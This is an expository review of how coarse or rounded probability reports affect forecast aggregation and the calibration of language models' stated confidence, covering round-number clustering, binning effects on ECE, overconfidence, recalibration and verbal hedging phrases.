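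Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared several methods of combining forecasts on 899 Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts. The Brier score was 0.122 for the mean probability, 0.121 for the median and 0.116 for the log-odds pool. Extremizing the log-odds pool away from 50% lowered the score to 0.111, and extremizing it away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", lowered it to 0.106. Sevilla acknowledges that nobody would have known the 36% beforehand. The extremizing factor, close to 1.73 for large groups, came from a theorem by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden rather than from the Metaculus data, which removes one source of overfitting.

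### How coarse reports change the extremizing factor

More often, analysts choose the factor that would have worked best on past forecasts. If those forecasts were coarse, the factor also reflects the effects of the coarsening.

The best factor for combining the five independent forecasts of 0.64 is 5. If the forecasters round to 0.60, the best factor is 7.1, because it also has to correct for the rounding. If they believe 0.66 and round to 0.70, it is only 3.9. These departures from 5 are due to rounding, not to how much evidence the forecasters share. An analyst who fitted 7.1 to the rounded reports and then applied it to exact forecasts of 0.64 would get 0.98 instead of 0.947.

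People who say 50% when they have no idea have a similar effect. Suppose that in a group of ten, six people have read the same report and correctly say 80%, while the other four know nothing and say 50%. The average is 68%, and multiplying its log odds by 1.84 brings it back to 80%. Needing this factor makes the group look as if it had pooled separate evidence, although all six informed members relied on the same report. If all ten had read the report, the same factor would turn a correct 80% into 93%.

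On a very coarse scale, the best extremizing factor can also change with the mix of questions. Suppose a team's members share all their evidence and are perfectly calibrated, so their beliefs need no extremizing. They believe 99% on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, but the form offers only 25% and 75%, so they report 75% for both. Any factor then gives easy and hard questions the same adjusted forecast. If half the questions are easy, events reported at 75% happen 77% of the time, and the best factor is 1.1. If four fifths are easy, they happen 90% of the time, and the best factor is 2.0.

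Coarse reports also obscure how much forecasters disagree, which may help in choosing the extremizing factor. In a comment on Sevilla's post, Neyman suspects that forecasts that vary less need less extremizing, because the forecasters probably share more information. But ten people who all say 70% may hold beliefs anywhere from 65% to 75%, so part of their agreement may come from the scale. An analyst should therefore refit the factor whenever the report scale changes, and test it on questions not used to fit it.

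### Pooling repeated forecasts from a language model

Developers can ask a language model the same question many times and pool the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging independent forecasts from its system was far more accurate than using a single one. It illustrates why with a forecaster that says 0% or 100% at random, which has an expected Brier score of 0.5. Averaging many such answers gives 50%, which has a better score of 0.25. The median of ten forecasts, and the mean without the highest and lowest, did about as well as the plain mean.

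*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether company takeovers will go through. The system takes the median of five forecasts, all based on the same research. The temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary at random, is only 0.2.

Language models favour round numbers, as people do. Averaging answers rounded to tens removes the rounding error if the underlying estimates are spread widely enough, as they were in the group with a standard deviation of five points. But a model run repeatedly at a low temperature on the same research may well produce estimates that differ by only a point or two. If they average 33%, nearly all the answers will be 30%, and collecting a hundred answers instead of five will not remove the error. If the answers are pooled by their median instead of their mean, most of any cancellation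 between rounding errors is lost.

Rounding errors cancel only if the estimates are widely spread and each favourite number lies in the middle of the range it stands for. If a model writes 85% for everything between 75% and 90%, estimates spread evenly over that range average 82.5%, but the pooled answer is 85% however many samples the developer takes.

Rounding errors are too small to explain much of the gain from pooling. An error of three percentage points adds 0.0009 to the expected Brier score of an otherwise calibrated forecast, which a test on a few hundred questions would be unlikely to detect. So the finding that the median does about as well as the mean is compatible with rounding errors that pooling does not reduce at all.

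Using different models might widen the spread of estimates, but the models may share much of the same information and tendencies. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites evidence that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated, and that a model's accuracy does not determine how much it adds to a pool. It also describes a 2024 study in which the median of twelve language models was about as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters. Agreement among correlated models is weak grounds for extremizing, much like agreement among advisers who read the same report.

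Rounding could do more damage in systems that multiply estimates together. *LEAP* (2026) uses separate model calls to estimate a prior and the strength of each piece of evidence, then combines them with Bayes' rule. It includes safeguards, but any method of this kind can accumulate small errors. If ten independent pieces of evidence each favour an event by 1.2 to 1, then from even prior odds, each alone would raise the event's probability to 54.5%, and all ten together would raise it to 86%. But a model that expressed each piece of evidence as a probability and rounded it to the nearest 10% would write 50% ten times, and the combined forecast would stay at 50%.

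## Language models asked for confidence from 0 to 100

The simplest way to find out how sure a language model is of an answer is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. Researchers call this verbalized confidence, and it works even when developers can't see the model's internal probabilities. The scale has 101 possible values, but Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models used only 15 to 28 of them.

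Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the exam collection MMLU, 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Favourite number (share of answers) | Three commonest numbers | Distinct numbers | Accuracy at the favourite | Accuracy overall |
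|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 21 | 85% | 81% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 83% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 71% | 68% |

Multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of the models' reports. Survey respondents round in a similar way, but their most common answer is often 50, whereas every model's most common answer was 90 or above.

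The confidence value a model reports most often gives little information about whether a particular answer is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% of all its answers. The 21-point gap between reported confidence and accuracy on these answers accounts for 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.14 of its ECE of 0.15.

Dai and Wang also report the entropy of the numbers, a measure of how varied they are. A model that used all 101 values equally often would have an entropy of 6.66 bits, and one that used only two values equally often would have 1 bit. The six models' entropies ranged from 0.95 to 1.88 bits. These figures are too low to match the shares in the table (Gemini's shares imply at least 1.3 bits), but even the corrected values would be far below 6.66.

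### Longer, shorter and stranger scales

Dai and Wang then changed the scale and measured how well the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones, mainly using meta-d′, a measure from psychology. The analyst picks a cut-off, such as 90% of the scale, and finds the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers with confidence above it. Each share corresponds to a position on a bell curve, and meta-d′ is the distance between the two positions in standard deviations. It is 0 if the shares are equal, and about 1 if 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones are above the cut-off. Dividing meta-d′ by a related measure of task performance gives an efficiency ratio, which should be 1 if the reports reflect all the available information about correctness.

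The first experiment varied the length of the scale. Averaged over the six models and an older one, Llama-3-8B, the efficiency ratio was 0.70 on a 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. Every model did best on 0–20, though often by a small margin. GPT-5.2 went from 0.92 on the standard scale to 0.95, and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Dai and Wang tested two models further and found a gain of the same size when they raised the temperature.

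The 21 steps of the 0–20 scale stand for 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. The models already mostly report these values on the 0–100 scale, so the shorter scale removes almost nothing they were using. The shorter scale may help because it changes which answers are round numbers. Confidences of 85%, 90% and 95% become 17, 18 and 19, none of which is a multiple of five. On MMLU, 94% of GPT-5.2's reports were multiples of five on the 0–100 scale, compared with 61% on the 0–20 scale.

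In the second experiment, the scale still ended at 100 but started at 20, 40 or 60, and the prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence. Starting at 20 made little difference. Starting at 60 reduced GPT-5.2's efficiency ratio from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. The models kept their answers near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3.1% of the range from 60 to 100, or little more than one point.

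The third experiment used irregular ranges such as 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79. About 20% of the whole numbers in these ranges are multiples of five, but the models chose them 69% to 83% of the time. On a scale from 3 to 38, they chose multiples of five 58% to 68% of the time, and up to 21% of the reports were clearly outside the range. Changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 slightly lowered every model's efficiency ratio.

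One reason to be careful with these ratios is that changing the scale also changes which reports count as confident. Dai and Wang put the cut-off at 90% or 95% of every scale, but the 0–100 scale has ten values above 90%, while the 0–20 scale has two and the 0–10 scale has one.

The other reason is that some of the published figures contradict each other. Dai and Wang also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. They report 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their other figures show that about 65% of its wrong answers had a confidence of 100. A correct answer can at best tie with those, so the AUROC could be at most about 0.6. The clustering result is fairly safe because other studies have also found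 it, but the small advantage of the 0–20 scale needs replication.

### Why models choose round numbers

Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every token (a word, a number, or part of one) that could come next. Dai and Wang found that on the 0–100 scale, multiples of five had 92% of the probability for LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94% for Qwen3-235B. On the 0–20 scale, the shares were 67% and 70%. Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often round numbers appear in the text that models learn from.

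The probabilities show that the models strongly prefer round numbers, but not why. How often numbers appear in text does not fully explain how models choose them in other tasks either. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probabilities that models give to each whole number when asked for a random one. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, chose multiples of ten about as often as other numbers, excluding the ends of the range. After instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, the models almost never chose multiples of ten. If round numbers were just easier for a model to produce, tuned models should favour them here too. They may instead have learned what kind of number suits each request, since people seldom find 83% natural as a confidence or 50 natural as a random number.

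Models also round when they give financial advice. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that 89% to 100% of the percentages in models' suggested investment portfolios were multiples of five when the models had no web search. Search lowered the share to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 family, so these models rounded less when they had more information.

### One bin edge can double the ECE

Clustered reports make the ECE very sensitive to the choice of bins. On the same MMLU answers from GPT-5.2, Dai and Wang measured an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the two values were 0.115 and 0.078.

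The paper reports in its text that going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins changes GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 13%. But in its table, the ECE rises from 0.082 with 10 bins to 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, a 24% increase overall.

Suppose a model reports 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 equally often, and is right on 98%, 90% and 85% of those answers. If all three values share a bin, the mean confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy is 0.91, so the ECE is 0.04. If 0.90 falls in the bin below, it has a gap of 0.08. The other two values have a mean confidence of 0.975 and an accuracy of 0.875, so their gap is 0.10, and the ECE is

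(1/3) × 0.08 + (2/3) × 0.10 = 0.093

With ten equal-width bins, 0.90 is on an edge. Software that puts edge values in the upper bin returns a calibration error of 0.04, and software that puts them in the lower bin returns 0.093. With 15 bins the edge is at 0.933, so the result is 0.093 under either rule. The choice of binning can therefore more than double the measured calibration error for the same set of answers.

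Equal-mass bins don't solve this, because they split identical reports between bins, and about 41% of GPT-5.2's MMLU reports were exactly 95. Therefore, 0.051 is not necessarily closer to the true value than 0.082.

Grouping the answers by distinct value, as early studies of weather forecasts did, removes the problem. In the example, the gaps are then 0.08, 0.05 and 0.15, which average 0.093. For GPT-5.2, the measured error would be at least 0.102, because splitting the 20 bins further can't lower it.

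GPT-5.2 used 23 values on MMLU, and the 20 least common accounted for only about 170 answers, an average of eight or nine each. With groups that small, chance alone could still add about 0.02 to the ECE. An analyst can publish the number of answers and the accuracy for each value, so that readers can see which gaps between confidence and accuracy are based on only a few answers.

Ties also affect measures that don't use bins. Developers often discard a model's answers below a confidence threshold to make the rest more accurate. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, studied this with Qwen3-32B, which used only eight confidence values when judging whether film reviews were positive. Discarding 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Raising the threshold to get above 98% meant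 discarding 39.7%, because the model used no confidence value in between.

A common way to score a confidence method is to plot accuracy against the share of answers discarded and measure the area under the curve. If the analyst joins the points with straight lines, the score gives credit for thresholds that don't exist. A method that asked Qwen3-32B each question four times and used the level of agreement as its confidence came first of five with straight lines and last with steps. (A developer could also discard tied answers at random, which would give results closer to the straight lines.)

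### Models that nearly always report the maximum

Some models give nearly all their answers a confidence close to 100. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions. On average, they gave a confidence of 95 or more on 91.7% of the questions, although their accuracy was 59% to 76%. Two of the models never gave a confidence below 50.

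Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small on-device language model that Apple provides to app developers. Its average confidence on factual questions was 98.8, and its ECE was 70 percentage points, so it was right less than a third of the time. The AUROC was 0.47, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The choice of bins hardly matters for such a model, because nearly all its reports have the same value and the ECE is the average confidence minus the accuracy.

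These models were small, and the prompts were simple. Cacioli notes that another study found graded confidence in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. The small models' stated confidence was also somewhat related to whether their answers were right. It was slightly lower on harder questions, and the AUROC for the seven models was between 0.53 and 0.68. But this came from the few answers below the maximum. Nine out of ten answers had the same confidence, so the signal is of little use to a developer.

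### Where the high numbers come from

Training is one likely cause of language models' overconfidence. Many developers train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, that scores its responses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct, which teaches the language model to sound sure. Other training methods reward only a correct final answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that this also produces overconfidence, because it concentrates the model's probability on a few responses.

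A second possibility is that the number reflects the model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models gave a confidence and later chose whether to commit to their answer or abstain. The confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A developer who reads "95" as a 95% chance of being correct may therefore be mistaking a sign that the model will stick to its answer for a measure of accuracy.

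In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside two small models. They took questions that the models had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, and asked for the confidence again. In many cases, the reported confidence was lower for the correct answer than for the model's own wrong one. By comparing the model's internal activity in the two cases, they found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raise the reported confidence.

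Changing the activity of ten such components greatly improved calibration. On questions about little-known facts, the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.570 to 0.018 with the strongest method and to 0.063 with a milder one. But the milder method had the better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161. The answers were the same in both cases, so the strongest method had probably removed useful differences between reports as well as overconfidence. A developer who chose by ECE alone would have picked the less informative version.

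These models seem to contain the information needed for better reports. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Gemma's internal activity just after the answer explains differences in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities do not.

### Training models to use more of the scale

One remedy is to reward a model for accurate confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer with confidence p, and −p² for a wrong one. Since 2p − p² equals 1 − (1 − p)², the reward is the negative Brier score, plus 1 if the answer is correct. Training with this reward made the model much less confident when it was wrong.

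Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that such rewards often leave reports clustered. They studied three models that initially gave a confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of their answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the responses it produces, so a model that seldom reports a confidence such as 30% gets little feedback on doing so.

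In their simplified analysis, training pushes a model towards a value with a force equal to the probability that the model reports the value, multiplied by how far that value's reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model is right on 30% of some type of question, but reports 95% in 999 out of 1,000 attempts and 30% in the other. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.63 for a report of 95% and 0.21 for a report of 30%. The report of 30% is far better, but the force towards it is about 0.001 × 0.42 = 0.00042. If the model reported the two values equally often, the force would be about 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105, or 250 times as strong.

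Qwen3-8B showed the effect after training with a reward of this type. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a step before reinforcement learning. They have the model answer each training question 50 times. The confidence target for each response is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, the target is 70% for a correct response and 20% for a wrong one. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target, so that the model practises using the whole scale.

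With this step, the ECE after reinforcement learning fell from 14.5 to 8.6 percentage points on maths problems and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other questions. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with different report scales:

| Report scale | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, medium, high | 15.9 | 0.796 | 20.3 | 0.677 |
| whole numbers 0–9 | 14.1 | 0.841 | 16.7 | 0.694 |
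| steps of 0.05 | 12.1 | 0.861 | 19.3 | 0.712 |
| steps of 0.01 | 8.6 | 0.863 | 18.2 | 0.713 |

Going from steps of 0.05 to steps of 0.01 barely improved the ranking of right and wrong answers, which fits the earlier finding that the first few categories help the most. The ECE on maths problems fell by 3.5 points. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 moves a report by at most 2.5 points, so rounding can't explain the whole drop. The rest may come from the training or from the evaluation bins.

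Training a model to report its confidence can also produce a very coarse scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to report how often it got a question right in ten attempts. The planned version failed because it kept only the questions the model usually got right, so nearly all the training targets were high. In a second version with all the questions, the AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774. But the model reported almost only 5% or 95%, because it had got 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong. The accuracy of its answers also fell by 7.5 points.

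Some researchers avoid written numbers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reserves two special tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence. This gives a continuous value that the developer can train directly, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

### What recalibration can restore

Recalibration works well on Gemma's two reports, 5% and 95%. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time, and answers given 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time. Replacing the reports with these frequencies would lower the Brier score on those questions from about 0.206 to 0.175.

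Relabelling can't separate answers that were given the same number, just as it can't separate events that were all called "likely". Cacioli makes this point about models that always report the maximum: "No post-hoc rescaling can recover what was never emitted." *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example where the resulting loss is large. The example amounts to a model that is right on 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, sees equally many of each, and always reports 50%. The model is calibrated, but giving both kinds of question the same number adds 0.4² = 0.16 to its Brier score. If it always reported 95% instead, relabelling 95% as 50% would remove the additional 0.45² = 0.2025 but not the 0.16.

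Some recalibration methods lose information. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, can merge neighbouring values but can't reverse their order, as *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) points out. In the bin-edge example, accuracy falls from 98% to 85% as confidence rises from 0.90 to 1.00. Isotonic regression would replace all three confidence values with 0.91, which raises the Brier score by 0.0029 compared with replacing each value with its own accuracy. With few answers per value, merging may still be safer, because the reversed order could be due to chance.

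The new labels also depend on the mix of questions. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, the ECE rose from 0.10 on the easiest problems to between 0.31 and 0.41 on the harder half. A single table of corrected values for all problems would understate the model's reliability on easy problems and overstate it on hard ones.

One way to separate answers that have the same reported number is to use the token probabilities behind it. If a model writes "95", it may have given the digit 9 a probability of 70% on one question and 99% on another. Merdjanovska and colleagues average the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. For the film reviews, this turned eight confidence values into 630. Over four datasets, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670, while the ECE hardly changed (0.235 and 0.234). Most of the new distinctions were therefore very fine, and the values still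 needed recalibration.

Confidence can also be estimated from agreement between repeated answers. For Apple's model, Pandey and colleagues found that agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia questions, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement had roughly twice the resolution of stated confidence but took about ten times as much computation.

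Agreement among samples isn't always better than stated confidence. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, it had the lower AUROC, only 0.573 with four samples. It seems to help most when the stated numbers are nearly constant. Agreement is also coarse, since with three samples, the number supporting an answer can only be zero, one, two or three.

Repeated answers can also share the same mistake. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and eight from Claude Sonnet. For four of the DeepSeek answers and two of the Claude answers, all three additional samples supported the wrong answer.

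## Language models that express uncertainty in words

Few people who ask a chatbot a question also ask for a confidence from 0 to 100. Chatbots usually express any doubt in a phrase such as "probably" or "I believe", and often they express none. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) cites a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from extracts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers.

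When a model hedges, its phrase gives only a rough probability and the reader has to guess the number, as with an intelligence analyst's "likely". But researchers can have a model translate numbers into words and words into numbers as often as they like, which they can't do with analysts, so both steps are easy to measure.

### The numbers models give to words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, from the small open model Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eleven expressions ranging from "impossible" to "certain". Each prompt gave one expression without context and asked for a whole number from 0 (it will definitely not happen) to 100 (it definitely will). Each model answered ten times per expression. The paper compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages from 20 studies of human readers.

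On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people did for most other words. The human averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, so the models' numbers are about 5 points higher per word. The excess may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the evidence is weak. The difference was 2.1 points (p = 0.05), and it was not significant when the prompt also asked for an explanation.

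Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may underestimate the risk the model expressed. That would follow if the word stands for the same probability when a model writes it as when a model reads it. Even then, the five-point gap is small compared with the disagreement among human readers, whose estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 points in the experiment with US intelligence sentences.

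Asking for an explanation made most models' answers less variable, but not closer to people's. It also caused some errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a high probability. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes estimated how likely someone was to type the prompt, and so gave "almost certain" a 1% chance.

### From number to word and back

In the round-trip test, Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers. Each model made 150 round trips from 26 different starting numbers.

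A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of about 25. A model that uses k different numbers has an average error of at least 25/k, and it reaches that minimum if the numbers are evenly spaced and it always picks the nearest one. A scale with k equal categories also has an average error of 25/k, so dividing 25 by a model's error gives the number of equal categories that would produce the same error. The last column of the table shows this number.

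| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Average error | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 | below 1 |

GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers but preserved the original probability only about as well as five or six equal categories would, so the count of different numbers overstates its precision. Gemma 4 8B returned 20, partly because it chose about three different phrases when given the same starting number five times.

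The test results also put a lower bound on the loss of accuracy. If the starting numbers are calibrated probabilities, the Brier score rises by the average squared round-trip error, which is at least the square of the average error. The rise is therefore at least 0.002 for GPT-5.5 and 0.023 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Using a scale with two equal categories raises the score by 0.021.

A table of past round trips from number to phrase and back would correct part of this error. For example, it would correct the error of a model that always writes "likely" for 60% and reads it as 70%. To measure the loss that the table can't correct, an analyst could group the trials by phrase and compute the variance of the starting numbers within each group. GPT-5.4 nano had an average error of 26.8, worse than always answering 50, but its answers were clearly related to the starting numbers.

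A model can also do well on this test and still mislead people. If it writes "possible" for 50% and reads "possible" as 51%, the round-trip error is one point, but a person who takes the word to mean 37% underestimates the model's probability by 13 points.

### Choosing a phrase for a known probability

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the step from numbers to words in more realistic settings. They gave nine models the output of an imaginary prediction system as 100 sampled probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The predictions were about floods, cancer, allergic reactions to a drug, bets, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was.

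Their calibration score, unlike an ECE, measures how consistently stronger phrases go with higher numbers, with a deduction for phrases the model never uses. A perfect score is 1. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and Qwen3-4B 0.70, and the other models scored lower. For uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 even though it always chose the same phrase for the same input.

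A model could get a perfect score even if every phrase it chose was too strong, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the models' choices with expert definitions of the likelihood phrases. GPT-5.4 differed from those definitions by 8 percentage points on average, and most of the other models by 24 to 41.

Stating the exact parameters of each distribution in the prompt did not raise the scores. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in putting numbers into words, not in summarising the samples. Their conclusion is convincing for likelihood, where the parameter was the most probable value.

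The low scores for uncertainty are harder to interpret. Even the widest distributions in the study had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a model may have been right never to call a prediction "completely uncertain". The deduction for unused phrases is also severe. Under its logarithmic version, a model that uses only two of the seven phrases scores 0.36 even if it orders them perfectly. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers scored the phrases against the variance of the distribution instead of the original parameter.

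### Scoring hedged prose

Free text is harder to score than a choice from seven phrases, because a model can write "if memory serves" or combine several hedges in a sentence. One solution is a mapper, a small model that turns a whole sentence into a confidence score. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models write answers at different levels of confidence. They sampled 10,000 sentences and had five crowd workers rate the confidence of each one from 0 to 100. A mapper trained on such ratings had a root-mean-square error of about 7 points on test sentences, compared with about 13.5 for GPT-5 on the same task.

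The test is easier than it sounds, because Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for the intended level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and they tested the mapper only on sentences with at least three remaining ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others probably came from people who read the sentence differently. The mapper therefore predicts a typical reader's number, but not how much readers' numbers vary. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that for "I believe the answer is apple", both 30% and 70% would be reasonable.

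In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) keep that variation by giving each expression a distribution of numbers. They compute the ECE as if the number a reader assigns to an expression were drawn at random from its distribution.

The two treatments can give very different results. Suppose a model begins every answer with "I believe", and half of its readers take this to mean 30% and the other half 70%. The first treatment compares the model's accuracy with the average, 50%. The second compares it with 30% and with 70% separately, then averages the two gaps.

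| Answers that are right | ECE with one number | ECE with a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The single number gives the error of the average reader, and the distribution gives the average error of individual readers. For a single phrase, the second can't be smaller than the first, for the same reason that a binned ECE can't exceed the true one. (With several phrases this may fail, because the second method pools readers who arrive at the same number from different phrases, and their errors can cancel.)

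The distribution seems better for judging the effect on users, because each user acts on their own reading. But a developer who sees an ECE of 0.20 may not be able to lower it by improving the model's confidence estimates. The readers' disagreement alone keeps the error at 0.20 as long as the model writes "I believe" and its accuracy is between 30% and 70%.

Tao and colleagues used their mapper to score answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.54 when the prompt contained only the question. Adding an instruction to hedge if uncertain lowered the ECE to 0.20 and raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5 hardly changed, with an ECE of 0.47 under both prompts.

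### Phrases in a model's own answers

A mapper uses human meanings, but a model might consistently use a phrase to mean something different. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such meanings. They compiled a table of 115 phrases with numbers from human studies, then fitted a new number to each phrase to best predict whether a model's answers were correct.

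For GPT-4o on science questions, the fitted value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 in the human table, while the value for "I think" was 0.710, compared with 0.630. The fitted values are relative scores, not accuracies, since "likely" got exactly zero, but they suggest that answers with "I think" were more reliable than those with "very likely", the opposite of what a reader would expect. On school maths problems, the human table gave GPT-4o's phrases an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, and the fitted table raised it to about 0.6. Duan and colleagues fitted the values to a few hundred questions per dataset, so those for rare phrases are probably unreliable.

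Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling further answers and counting how many did not contradict it, regardless of whether the sentence was correct. Averaging these estimates over every sentence with "probably", for instance, gives the confidence that "probably" stands for in that model. They did this for 13 models on 11 datasets.

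Within a dataset, the averages for different phrases were close together, with a standard deviation of 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. The averages also shifted between tasks. A table made on one dataset predicted the confidence behind new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on others.

Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and without it the order of the phrases was much less stable across datasets. The rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, most of the dependable information is in whether a sentence contains a hedge, so dozens of phrases may work as a scale with little more than two categories.

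### Training models to hedge

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method from Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trains a model to match its phrases to its internal confidence. It has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question.
2. For each answer, compute the share of the other answers that do not contradict it.
3. Look up this share in a table of nine phrases, and rewrite the answer to include the phrase.
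4. Train the model on the rewritten answers.

The table comes from the human meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues. For example, it assigns "possible" to shares from 40% to 55% and "likely" to shares from 55% to 70%.

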